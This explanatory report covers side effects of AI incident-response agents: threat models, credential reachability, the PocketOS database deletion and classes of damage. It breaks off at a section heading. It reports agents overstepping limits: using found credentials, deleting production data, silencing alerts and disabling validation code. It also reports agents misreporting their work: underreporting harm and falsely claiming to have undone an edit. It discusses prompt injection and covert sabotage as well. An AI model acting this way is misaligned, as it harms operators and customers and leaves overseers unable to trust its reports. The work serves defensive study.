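# Side Effects of AI Incident-Response Agents on Production Systems: Threat Models and Sandbox Tests

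## Incident-response agents and what a threat model covers

An incident-response agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop to diagnose a system fault and, where its permissions allow, repair it. At each step the model selects a tool and receives the result, continuing until it classifies the fault as resolved. It uses the same tools as a human operator, including command shells, database clients and the control interfaces of cloud providers. Production means the live systems and data that real users depend on, and permission to repair production also lets an agent damage it. Such damage is called a side effect, which is either a change by the agent that the repair did not require or harm that a required change causes elsewhere.

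Companies already sell and run these agents, and some change production systems without human approval. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 185 records, found fairly strong evidence for agents that read monitoring data and diagnose faults. The evidence was much less complete for agents that change configurations or run the whole cycle themselves.

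### An example system: the online shop

The running example is an imaginary online shop. Its order service, the program that takes customers' orders, runs in containers, which are packages that each hold a program and everything it needs to run. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, starts containers on a cluster (a group of machines) and replaces containers that fail. It manages them in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that start and stop together. The order service has 12 identical pods, which all write to one database that the billing service also uses.

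The shop's programs emit telemetry: logs of events, metrics such as response times, and traces that follow a single request from service to service. The programs prove their identity to one another with credentials such as passwords, keys and tokens, which also determine what their holder may do. Engineers test changes in staging, a copy of the shop that no customer uses.

The shared database is a hazard, meaning an ordinary feature of an environment that makes a natural action harmful without anyone intending it to. An engineer who has worked at the shop for a year knows to be careful with the database, but an agent knows this only if it happens to read about it.

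### From alert to verification

Suppose the shop releases a new version of the order service, and within minutes checkout takes longer than the team's limit. Monitoring software raises an alert, which would wake the engineer on call if the team had no agent, but an agent can receive it automatically. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes this process for AWS DevOps Agent, the incident-response agent of Amazon's cloud business. An alarm sends a notification, which starts a small program. The program signs the details of the alarm and posts them to the agent, which begins to investigate.

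The next step is diagnosis, for which a human opens dashboards, searches the logs and asks what changed. The agent runs much the same queries, but faster and several at once. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that Google's internal tool AI Alert has about two minutes to collect recent changes, related anomalies and similar past incidents. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping services running.) AI Alert can only read data. A second Google agent, AI Operator, tests several hypotheses in parallel and then selects a repair. In the shop, an agent of this kind would find that the new version holds its database connections open too long, leaving none available.

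Remediation is any action meant to end the incident. Here the agent could roll the order service back to the old version, switch off the new feature, restart the 12 pods, raise the database's connection limit, or cut off the sessions that have been open longest. Any of these might bring checkout times down. The first three act on the order service, though a restart can disturb the database when 12 pods reconnect at once. The last two act directly on the database, which billing also uses. Bilal and colleagues discuss a similar incident, in which a service is slow after a routine deployment. They would have the agent send every change through policy checks and then a canary rollout, which applies the change to a small part of the system first and undoes it if things get worse.

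In the last stage, verification, AI Operator waits for a set period after its repair. If the alert clears, the loop ends, and if the incident continues, the agent investigates again and forms a new plan. This is a sensible way to check the repair, but it is weak at detecting side effects because an alert about slow checkout can clear while billing is failing. A human responder might make the same error, but the engineer who used to decide when an incident was over may now hear about the incident only afterwards.

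Incident-response agents appeal to operators because they could save time. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that suggested hypotheses alone cut the mean time to mitigate an incident by 10% in Google's own A/B tests, and that automatically assembled investigation dashboards cut it by roughly 44% for the incidents they support. Both figures are for tools that helped human responders, and the paper gives no comparable figure for AI Operator acting alone.

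### Outages and security incidents

The shop's slow checkout is a service outage, meaning that customers lose a service, usually because of a non-malicious fault such as a bad release or a full disk. A security incident is an actual or suspected intrusion, and the responder has to shut the intruder out, for instance by isolating machines, revoking credentials or blocking network addresses, while preserving evidence. An action that helps in one case can do harm in the other. For example, restarting a pod is a routine remedy for an outage, but during an intrusion it may erase the memory that investigators wanted to examine.

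Outage repair and security overlap in practice, because fixing an outage may mean editing a security control. The AWS examples that Help Net Security describes are connectivity failures in which a company's own firewall blocks legitimate traffic because of a deny list, a rule with the wrong priority, or traffic that leaves by one route and returns by another. An agent that opened the firewall too far would restore service and clear the alert but leave the system exposed.

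In both kinds of incident, the work is urgent, so people have little time to review what the agent proposes. The agent also needs wide access, because nobody knows beforehand where the fault lies.

### What current products may do alone

AWS (2026) made DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March for systems on its own cloud, on other clouds and in customers' own data centres. At first the agent investigated and made recommendations, and AWS advised customers to give its roles read-only permissions. From 25 August, it could also make changes. Takayama (2026) tested the new feature in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* and quotes the rules from AWS's guide.

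A customer must first switch the feature on and register a role, which is a named set of permissions for the agent to use. The ready-made policy for that role, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), permits every action on every resource, except in nine families of services that deal mostly with accounts, identities and credentials. AWS treats these permissions as an upper limit. An operator must approve each change, and the agent then receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation on the approved resource. The agent is also restricted to a list of operations that AWS maintains. Even with approval, it cannot delete resources or change the permission boundaries that constrain it. In Takayama's first trial, the agent could not restore a missing database access rule because that operation was not on the list. In the second, it asked to add a network route, Takayama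 approved the change, and the demonstration application recovered.

In November, AWS let teams connect a whole organisational unit, a group of accounts, to DevOps Agent in one step. This widens what the agent can investigate, but under the August rules, changes still require a role in each account. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) then covered the release of AWS Ops Agent, which AWS calls the next evolution of DevOps Agent. The approval rules above are for DevOps Agent, and its successor may not keep them all.

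Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has separate settings for permissions and run mode. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, each agent has its own identity with either Reader access, which is enough for diagnosis, or Privileged access, which includes the right to change resources. A Reader agent that needs to act asks a user to lend it temporary authority. In Review mode, the agent proposes actions and a person approves them. Only administrators can give this approval, according to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*. In Autonomous mode, Microsoft says, pre-approved sub-agents carry out actions automatically. Microsoft also lists a ReadOnly mode. It says of the agent's possible actions, "If you can run it in az, your agent can run it too", where az is the command-line tool for the whole Azure cloud.

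An agent with Privileged access and an Autonomous trigger can therefore change live resources without consulting anyone at the time. Microsoft suggests that customers watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then switch a trigger to Autonomous if they consistently approve its proposals. That seems reasonable for common faults but is little help with rare ones, because a month of incidents may not include one where the usual restart interferes with a billing run.

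Google grades its agents from L0, where humans do everything, to L4, where the agent handles an incident from start to finish. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations, where a human must accept its proposal, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it acts alone. A separate control system, Actus, checks each request and can demote it from L3 to L2 if the risk looks high. In *AI in SRE*, a shorter companion piece, Malesevic and Heiser also say that agents mitigate autonomously "in some cases". Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that AI Operator has run across thousands of incidents, but they do not report how many repairs it made without approval or how many did harm.

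AWS requires human consent for every change, Microsoft lets a customer give it in advance for a type of incident, and Google makes it depend on the estimated risk.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system. It lists the things worth protecting (assets), the sources of harm, what each source can do, and what the defender is assumed to be able to trust. The rest of the model depends on these assumptions, because any safeguard fails against a source that can switch it off.

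*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) presents a threat model for agents that operate Kubernetes clusters and bases a containment design on it. The assets are the running workloads and their configuration, the credentials the agent can reach, confidential data, the agent's memory, and the audit trail. The trusted components are the core of Kubernetes, the operating system beneath it, and the software that enforces policy. The AI model is untrusted, as are everything it reads and any code it writes. The paper lists five "adversary capabilities", which an attacker can combine.

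| Capability | Meaning | In the example shop |
|---|---|---|
| A1, content injection | An adversary controls some text that the agent will read | A customer types an instruction into the delivery-note field, and the order service logs it |
| A2, malicious or compromised tool server | An adversary runs or takes over a service that supplies the agent's tools | An outside log-search service returns doctored results |
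| A3, malicious generated code | Through A1 or A2, an adversary influences code that the agent writes and runs | The agent runs a tainted clean-up script on the shared database |
| A4, low-privilege insider | Someone who may make requests of the agent uses it to exceed their own authority | A support clerk has the agent fetch billing records that the clerk may not open |
| A5, benign failure | No adversary: model error, hallucination or a feedback loop | The agent keeps restarting pods, and each restart slows checkout again |

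A5 is an odd entry in a list of adversary capabilities, but there is a good reason to include it. For A1, Podala Narasimha assumes the worst case, in which a successful injection gives the attacker complete control of the agent's tools ("we grant the attacker the agent"). Limits that hold under that assumption should also hold against an agent that has merely made a mistake, provided they cover the same actions. A drawback is that the model is of little use for estimating likelihood. The paper contains no measurements, and it has no separate entry for an agent that deliberately does harm without outside help.

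### Four causes of the same damage

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, classifies threats differently, by four causes of dangerous behaviour. It concerns a coding agent and a classifier that approves or blocks its actions, but the four causes apply fairly easily to incident response. Suppose the shop's agent fixes the slow checkout by ending every database session older than ten minutes. One of those sessions belongs to billing's nightly invoice run, which stops halfway, and thousands of customers go uncharged.

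The agent may have ended the billing session by mistake, assuming that all the old sessions belonged to the order service. If so, it misjudged the blast radius, which is everything that an action or credential can affect. Or it may have correctly identified the billing session and ended it anyway, because that was the quickest way to free connections. Anthropic calls the behaviour in the second case overeager. It is also called overreach, which means acting beyond the permitted scope to pursue the assigned goal, without hostile intent. The permitted scope is the set of changes that the task and its owner authorise, and here it covered only the order service.

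The third possibility is prompt injection, in which text planted in material the agent reads steers it towards an attacker's goal. The delivery note in the table would be an example if it told the agent to end all billing sessions. Lastly, the model may be misaligned, in Anthropic's usage meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. Covert sabotage is when such an agent deliberately causes harm and hides it behind apparent work on the assigned task. Here, the agent would make the invoice run fail on purpose and use the slow checkout as its excuse. In a post from the period of its Sonnet 4.6 model, Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this kind of misalignment in practice, though it evaluates every model for it before release.

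Unlike the Kubernetes paper, Anthropic divides failures without malicious intent into two categories and includes a disloyal model as a threat. Podala Narasimha distinguishes more finely among the people who might misuse the agent. An operator would want to use both sets of categories.

The cause hardly matters at the moment the agent acts because, as Anthropic itself points out, the defence in all four cases is to block the action. The cause does matter in testing. Testers put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which its actions are meant to have no outside effect. After each run, code called the verifier checks whether the repair worked and whether the agent damaged anything else. In the shop's sandbox, a verifier that inspects only the database will find the same dead invoice run in all four cases, so it can't distinguish the causes.

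To separate the causes, the testers have to change the environment and rerun the agent. They can label each session with its owner. If the damage stops, ignorance was probably the cause. If it continues, they can add an explicit order to leave billing alone. To test for injection, they need a matched control, which is a copy of the environment that differs only in lacking the planted note. Covert sabotage is the hardest cause to identify, because an agent that conceals its aims has a reason to behave well whenever it recognises a test.

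A test also provides evidence only about the causes of side effects that it includes. A hundred runs without side effects are no evidence about prompt injection if none of them contained planted text. Similarly, clear labels on database sessions do not stop an attacker who names the session he wants ended. Anthropic's classifier has a similar bias because the company tuned it to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, the two causes for which internal testing had supplied specific examples.

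## How tool access sets the limit of possible damage

An agent can do only what its tools and credentials allow, so its access sets an upper limit on the damage, whatever the cause. That limit is often higher than its official permissions would allow, because an agent that can read a system may find more credentials in it.

### From reading telemetry to running the cloud account

At the lowest level, the agent can only read telemetry. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 repair tasks on live Kubernetes systems, gives every agent read-only access to metrics and logs and varies what else the agent may do. In the shop, an agent with only this access could see that the database had run out of connections but could not free any. It could also read anything else the programs log. If the order service writes its whole configuration to the log at startup, including the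 database password, the agent can read the password.

One level up, the agent also gets a fixed menu of operator actions, such as restarting the order service or changing its number of pods, but it cannot run its own commands. The menu limits the kind of action better than the effect, since the agent chooses a value for most actions. Podala Narasimha gives the example of an agent that uses a legitimate scaling tool to set a production program to zero copies. Kubernetes' standard permission system grants permissions by verb and object type, so it can't by itself allow scaling but forbid scaling to zero. In the shop, the permission that lets the agent go from 12 pods to 15 also lets it shut down ordering. Menu actions can also widen the agent's access, for instance if "show configuration" prints a token.

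An agent with a shell in selected pods can run any command that the pod's user account may run. Fu and colleagues mostly use non-administrator accounts and read-only file systems, which makes it hard to tamper with the program itself. But the agent can still do whatever the program can do. The order service needs a database password, so an agent with a shell in one of its pods can use that password on the database that the service shares with billing. By default, Kubernetes also places a token for its control interface in each pod. Podala Narasimha lists opening a shell in a pod among the permissions that lead directly to greater privileges, along with reading stored secrets, issuing tokens for other programs' identities and editing the access rules.

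An agent that can rebuild a service can also read and edit its source code. If it edits the order service, the new version runs in all 12 pods with that service's credentials and survives restarts, whereas a change made inside a running container is usually lost when Kubernetes replaces the container. The agent may also find credentials in old versions of the code or in the build system, which has permission to publish new versions, often for more than one service.

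Cloud administration is the highest level of access. It lets the agent create and delete machines, disks, networks and identities, including the cluster, the backups and the logs that would show what it did. The agent can also issue itself new credentials, so it has little need to find existing ones. AWS's ban on deletions keeps DevOps Agent below this level in one important respect.

The order of these levels is only a rough guide. A shell in a pod that holds an administrator token is equivalent to cloud administrator access, so an operator needs to know what the agent can reach from its starting point.

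### Working out the reachable set

The reachable set is everything an agent can read or change by using its own credentials and any others it can obtain with them. To work it out, start with the credentials that the operator issues to the agent and call them C₀. For any set of credentials C, let R(C) be the resources they open. Let K(R(C)) be the credentials that the agent could read or create with that access. Each round adds the new credentials to the old:

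Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ∪ K(R(Cₙ))

The procedure stops when a round adds no new credentials. It must stop because a company has a finite number of credentials with different rights, and a round never removes any. The reachable set is then R(C\*), where C\* is the final set of credentials.

Suppose the shop gives its agent a narrow role that can read the order service's telemetry and configuration and restart that service's 12 pods. A year ago, while moving the shop's product pictures to new storage, an engineer put an administrator token for the cloud account in the order service's configuration file and forgot to remove it.

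| Round | Credentials used | What they open | New credentials found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's own role | Telemetry, the configuration file, restarts of the order service | The order service's database password and the administrator token |
| 2 | The database password and the administrator token | The shared database; every machine, disk, backup and stored secret in the cloud account | Billing's key for the payment company |
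| 3 | Billing's payment key | Charges and refunds at the payment company | None |

This agent can delete the shop's backups and refund its customers, although on paper it can do no more than restart the order service. Its permission to restart pods allows only those restarts, and everything else it can do comes from permission to read one file. If the engineer deleted the token, the agent would lose access to the cloud account but still have the password to the shared database.

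The calculation depends on accurate information about what each credential permits, which may be much more than its owner intended. Network access matters too, because an agent cannot use a database password if it cannot connect to the database. The procedure also leaves out software flaws. For example, containers share their host machine's kernel, and Podala Narasimha points out that one flaw in that kernel can be enough for code to escape the container.

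An agent may not use everything in the reachable set. It may never open the file, or it may leave the token alone. But there is some evidence that agents do use access they happen to find. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes offline simulations of reported incidents, including one in which an OpenAI agent entered Australian government health portals. In that simulation, agents built on five current models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 runs. None entered in 30 control runs without the hazard. The sample is small and covers one scenario, but the results were consistent. The American Bazaar reports, second-hand, that during testing Claude Opus 4.6 used a GitHub access token that was not its own.

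### Effects of read-only access

Read-only access prevents direct changes, but it doesn't prevent side effects. Queries use resources, and an agent can start several at once. If the shop's agent searches a year of orders for slow transactions, the database has to read a very large table while it is already short of connections, and checkout becomes slower. A broad log search can also slow down engineers who are searching the same logs to investigate the incident.

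Exposed secrets are a problem even if the agent never uses them. A password that the agent reads becomes part of the model's input and may then appear in an incident summary or a saved transcript that many employees can open. The shop would then have to replace the password. A read-only role can therefore be too broad. Podala Narasimha recommends read-only roles by default but excludes Kubernetes secrets from them.

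A wrong diagnosis from the agent can also do harm when a human acts on it. The shop's agent might blame billing for using up the database connections, and a tired engineer might then shut billing down. The agent's permissions don't limit this damage, because the engineer uses their own access.

Fu and colleagues collect results from other benchmarks that make this a realistic concern. Cloud-OpsBench, which tests diagnosis on recorded Kubernetes failures, reports a root-cause accuracy of 0.76 but an evidence-closure rate of only 0.38. Fu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that even correct diagnoses often lack grounding in the evidence. On ORCA-bench, another diagnosis test, the weakest model invented an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports. In a study called R2Act, between 39.5% and 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. None of these benchmarks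 measured how often a human responder would have noticed the error, so the figures are better evidence of the quality of the advice than of the resulting damage.

### Borrowed authority

Suppose the shop's support clerk, who is not allowed to open billing records, asks the agent why a customer paid twice. The agent queries the billing tables with its own credentials and includes the customer's payment history in its answer. The database allows the query because the agent has permission to read those tables, and it has no information about the clerk. Security engineers call this the confused-deputy problem, in which a program with broad permissions uses them on behalf of someone who has fewer.

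The clerk in this example did not trick the agent and may not have known that the records were off limits. A dishonest clerk could ask for other customers' records, or ask the agent to restart billing. Anyone who can give the agent tasks can in effect use its whole reachable set, unless something also checks the requester's rights. Podala Narasimha proposes that each tool allow only what both the agent and the requester are permitted to do. That works for the clerk, but an automatic alert has no human requester whose permissions could limit the agent's.

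The database log in this example names only the agent, so an investigator would need the agent's own records to find out who asked.

Agents can also act with a person's authority. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent asks a user for temporary authority, and the agents in Wang and colleagues' simulation used a sign-in that a person had left in the browser. In such cases, C₀ has to include the person's credentials for as long as the agent can use them.

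### The PocketOS deletion

According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was not an incident-response agent, but it ran into a fault and tried to repair it, much as such an agent would.

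The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the agent used it to delete the production volume with a single request to Railway. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and Railway's interface did not ask for confirmation.

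Railway's own post, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that Railway's interface carried out the request at once. Abdelwahab also writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database. He may be relying on Crane for that, because Railway would have seen the request but presumably not the session that led to it.

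The reachable set grew to include the production volume in two rounds. The agent's access to local files gave it the token, and the token gave it access to the volume. Crane writes that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do, so if he had worked out the reachable set beforehand, he would probably have got it wrong.

The two companies disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource and that "every token is effectively root", meaning it has full administrator rights. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious. If he is correct, Crane was wrong about environments. But the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab describes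 differ in where they work, and he mentions none that could only change domains. Only his fourth option, a sign-in method for outside applications, has finer permissions.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. The reply, which he calls a confession, listed the safety rules the agent had broken and said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model generated this text afterwards in answer to an accusing question, so it is not evidence of why the agent made the request. Railway confirms the request, and Crane says the rules match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's, but nothing outside the reply supports the claim about guessing.

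Wang and colleagues found that agents often underreported the harm they had done. Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. To find the causes, the researchers therefore ignored the agents' accounts and reran the agents with one element of the situation changed.

Crane says Railway stored a customer's volume backups on the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. This made the loss much worse at first, because the newest copy he could restore was three months old. His customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. He spent the next day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

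Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups, and states that PocketOS got back all its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message of 27 April in which Crane says that Railway's chief executive had told him of the recovery. Crane does not say in the message whether the recovery was complete.

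Before the incident, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but not one made by a program. Railway has since extended the delay to programs. In the forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, someone apparently on Railway's staff wrote that the company was separating backups from volumes, which fits Crane's description of how backups had worked.

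Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's built-in agent, which he says holds every destructive operation for the user to review. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, writes that he asked this agent to analyse a connection error and that it deleted the database and its disk and set up empty replacements. This would be closer to incident response than the PocketOS case, though it is one user's unverified report, and the thread contains no reply from Railway.

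Recovery can also depend on the level of access the agent used to do the damage. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside a running database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios". Railway had a snapshot for PocketOS because the agent had deleted a whole volume through Railway's interface. An agent with only a database password can reach much less than one with an account-wide token, but the hosting company may be less able to undo what it does.

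## What can be damaged and how the damage spreads

Even after a perfect repair, the system will differ from its earlier state, because the repair itself changes something and normal activity continues while the agent works. A shop, for example, keeps taking orders. Testers therefore have to decide which differences to count as side effects of the agent's work.

### The baseline for counting side effects

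The most useful baseline for measuring an agent's side effects is the state the system would have reached by the same moment after a minimal correct repair (M). A repair is correct if it ends the fault and leaves everything else working, and minimal if it contains no unnecessary step. The side effects are the differences between M and the state the agent leaves (F).

Suppose the faulty version of the order service goes live at 14:00 and the agent finishes its repair at 15:00. The minimal correct repair is to roll the service back. At 15:00, M consists of the old version on 12 pods, all the orders customers placed during that hour, and an undisturbed billing service. If the agent rolled the service back but also raised the database's connection limit, the higher limit is a side effect, even if it has not harmed anyone yet.

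Comparing F with the broken state at 14:00 gives a much less useful list. It would include the rollback, which the task required, and every new order, which customers placed.

An incident often has several acceptable repairs. Switching off the new feature fixes the slow checkout just as a rollback does, so the tester should compare F with whichever acceptable state is closest to it. Restarting the pods is not an acceptable repair, because the new version would soon exhaust its connections again.

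Sometimes every possible repair does some harm. If the only way to free a full disk is to delete yesterday's logs, M lacks those logs too, so the comparison shows no difference. The loss is still a side effect because a required change caused it, and the tester has to record it separately.

### Why "put everything back" is the wrong rule

It would be simpler to require that the agent leave everything as it was before. Researchers have tried versions of this rule on simple learning agents in small simulated worlds, using impact measures, which are penalties for changing the environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give their agent this total reward at each step:

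r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s has departed from s′, and β is the weight of the penalty. For d, they use relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the agent could reach other states. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses attainable utility, which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. With either measure, a badly chosen s′ produces bad behaviour.

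One choice for the baseline s′ is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent's only task was to walk to a goal square, but it also took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be a permanent change. An incident-response agent with the same baseline would have a reason to restore the shop's database from its 14:00 backup, which would delete an hour of orders.

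Another possible baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot with this baseline, rewarded for rescuing wrongly discarded items, might rescue a vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away. In the shop, checkout would have stayed slow without the agent, so an agent with this baseline could roll back, wait for the alert to clear, and then reinstall the faulty version.

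Both groups of researchers solve this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step and projecting both cases forward to catch delayed effects. This suits a penalty applied while the agent acts, but a tester with a finished run needs a single state to compare it with. M avoids both errors because it contains the customers' orders as well as the repair. The simulated agents were far simpler than language models, so these results are a reason to choose baselines carefully but weak evidence of what a current agent would do.

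### Eight classes of side effect

The differences between F and M can be grouped by what they damage, and one action often causes several classes of damage. Many of the examples below come from *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), which collects users' reports of harm by coding agents.

An agent loses data when it deletes or overwrites the only current copy. One user reported that an agent had deleted 3,421 lines of working code in an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that did not work. Corruption is harder to notice because the file or record still exists. Another agent's file-writing tool corrupted files by removing bytes from special characters.

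Availability suffers when the agent removes capacity or uses up a resource that several programs share. Restarting all 12 pods at once would take the shop offline until they came back. In one reported case, an agent found a process already using 401% of a processor, or about four processors' worth, and responded by starting more background servers.

Agents also change settings they weren't permitted to change, sometimes because they try several fixes and leave the failed ones in place. A developer who was patching a live deployment told an agent to add new code and modify nothing. The agent edited the configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely claimed to have undone the edit.

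Security controls are at risk because a control may be what stops a program from working, and removing it can quickly get the program running again. For example, an agent may open a firewall too far. In one reported case, an agent that was supposed to resolve type errors commented out the validation code that was producing them.

A repair that looks reasonable can destroy evidence or silence alerts. An agent may delete old logs to free space on a full disk, even though an investigator may need them a week later. An agent told to clear an alert about slow checkout can raise the alert's threshold from two seconds to ten, so checkout stays slow and nobody is notified.

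Disclosure happens when the agent moves information to where more people can read it. In one incident, a developer asked an agent to investigate an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's machine for credentials, took secrets from a settings file and put them into a web request, which left them in the logs of an outside service.

Incident-response agents can run up costs because adding capacity is a standard remedy for a slow system. The best example comes from setup work rather than an incident. A developer asked an agent for cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte dataset, and the agent chose a $375-a-month database and created duplicates of other services. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

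The last class is messages and payments that leave the company. Suppose the slow database causes 500 of the shop's payment jobs to report failure, although 200 of them had already charged the customer's card. If an agent reruns all 500 jobs, it charges 200 customers twice and sends each of them another confirmation.

The table rates each class for a typical case in the shop. These ratings are judgements, and the details of an incident can change them.

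| Class | Reversibility | Delay before harm | Reach | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or corrupted data | Depends on a recent, separate copy | None for deletion, up to months for corruption | Everyone who uses the data | High for deletion, low for corruption |
| Lost availability | Good, though lost sales stay lost | Seconds to hours | Every service that shares the resource | High |
| Settings changed outside scope | Easy once someone finds the change | Until the next restart, release or busy period | Every program that reads the setting | Low |
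| Weakened security | Easy for the control, hard for an intrusion that follows | Until an attacker finds the gap | Everything behind the control | Low, because everything still works |
| Destroyed evidence or silenced alerts | None for evidence, easy for alerts | Until the next incident or investigation | Responders and investigators | Very low |
| Disclosure | None, though the owner can replace a secret | Minutes to years | Everything that the secret opens | Low |
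| Cost | Easy to stop, hard to recover the money | Until the next bill, or later | The company's budget | Low until someone checks the bill |
| Outside messages or payments | Partial for payments, none for messages | Minutes | Customers and business partners | High, often through complaints |

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the surrounding system as well as on the action itself. PocketOS, for example, recovered its data because Railway kept disaster backups. A check that an agent makes a few minutes after its repair is least likely to catch damage that is both hard to see and slow to appear.

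### What users' reports can and cannot show

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues users had posted on the public GitHub pages of 13 widely used code models and coding tools. They used votes from three open-weight language models to select the issues that described safety problems, which left 789. Two annotators and one of the researchers then read those issues and removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs without operational consequences, leaving 547 confirmed incidents.

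System degradation, meaning that something stopped working or worked worse, occurred in 411 incidents (75.1%). Data loss occurred in 170 (31.1%), a security breach in 101 (18.5%) and financial loss in 48 (about 9%). The percentages total more than 100 because one incident can have several consequences. The annotators placed 326 incidents, almost 60%, in the top two grades of a five-point severity scale.

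These figures are shares of reported incidents, so they don't show how often runs cause harm. That rate would be the number of harmful runs divided by all runs, and nobody knows how often people used these tools over the same period. The 547 incidents could come from a hundred thousand runs or a billion. The researchers acknowledge that they "cannot estimate per-task failure probabilities" from confirmed failures alone.

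Even the share of each type of harm in the reports may differ from its share of harm in general, because people report what they notice and what annoys them. If agents deleted data in 1,000 runs and leaked a password in another 1,000, and users reported one deletion in ten but only one leak in a hundred, the researchers would find 100 deletions and 10 leaks. Harms that are hard to notice, such as silenced alerts, are probably underrepresented. Severe cases may be overrepresented, since few people report minor errors such as a misworded comment. The filtering also favoured precision over completeness, and the public pages leave out incidents that companies dealt with internally.

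Al Hasan and Biswas sometimes claim more than this evidence supports. They write that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy", partly because bug fixing and setup or configuration together account for over 65% of the incidents. But those tasks could account for most incidents because developers mostly use agents for them, even if they are no riskier than other tasks. Comparing severity gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on how often people assign each task, though it does depend on which failures they report. About 65% of the reported bug-fixing failures and 68% of the setup failures fell in the top two severity grades, whereas more than half of the optimisation and documentation failures were milder.

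The incidents involve coding agents, so they are only indirect evidence about incident response. But bug fixing and configuration are close to what an incident-response agent does, and the reports show that nearly all of the eight classes occur in real use.

### Twenty connections too few

Damage often appears in a service that the agent never touched. Each pod of the shop's order service keeps a pool of open database connections that its requests take turns using. A pool holds at most 20 connections, so the service's 12 pods use up to 240. Billing uses up to 40. The database allows 320, which leaves 40 to spare when both services use their maximum.

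The faulty version holds each connection for too long. Soon all 20 connections in a pod are busy, and customers' requests queue inside the pod even though the database still has room for more connections. The agent sees the queues and raises the pool size from 20 to 25. The order service can now use 300 connections, the queues shrink, checkout returns to normal speed and the alert clears. But total demand has risen to 340 connections, 20 more than the database allows.

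The shortage may not appear at once. If billing is nearly idle in the afternoon, the order pods can open all 300 connections without a conflict, and the faulty version tends to keep them open. When billing's nightly invoice run starts, it tries to open 40 connections but gets only 20. The agent closed the incident hours earlier, and the engineer who investigates the failed invoices will probably start with billing, even though nothing has changed there.

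| Order service | Order connections | Billing connections | Total | Spare, out of 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pods, pool of 20 (original) | 240 | 40 | 280 | 40 |
| 12 pods, pool of 25 (the agent's repair) | 300 | 40 | 340 | −20 |
| 15 pods, pool of 20 | 300 | 40 | 340 | −20 |
| 12 pods, pool of 23 | 276 | 40 | 316 | 4 |
| 13 pods, pool of 23 | 299 | 40 | 339 | −19 |

Scaling the order service from 12 pods to 15 has the same effect on billing as enlarging the pool, so forbidding the agent from taking only one of these actions would be little use.

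A careful agent that read the database's limit and billing's needs could calculate the largest safe pool as (320 − 40) / 12 ≈ 23.3, or 23 connections. Both services would then work. A comparison with M would still show a side effect, because spare capacity has dropped from 40 connections to 4. That is too few for even one extra pod, whereas the original settings left room for two. Kubernetes may start an extra pod during the next release or busy hour, and billing would then fail without anyone connecting the failure to the agent. A test that checks only whether every service works would miss this, as would one that runs the shop at its usual size.

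### How retries multiply a failure

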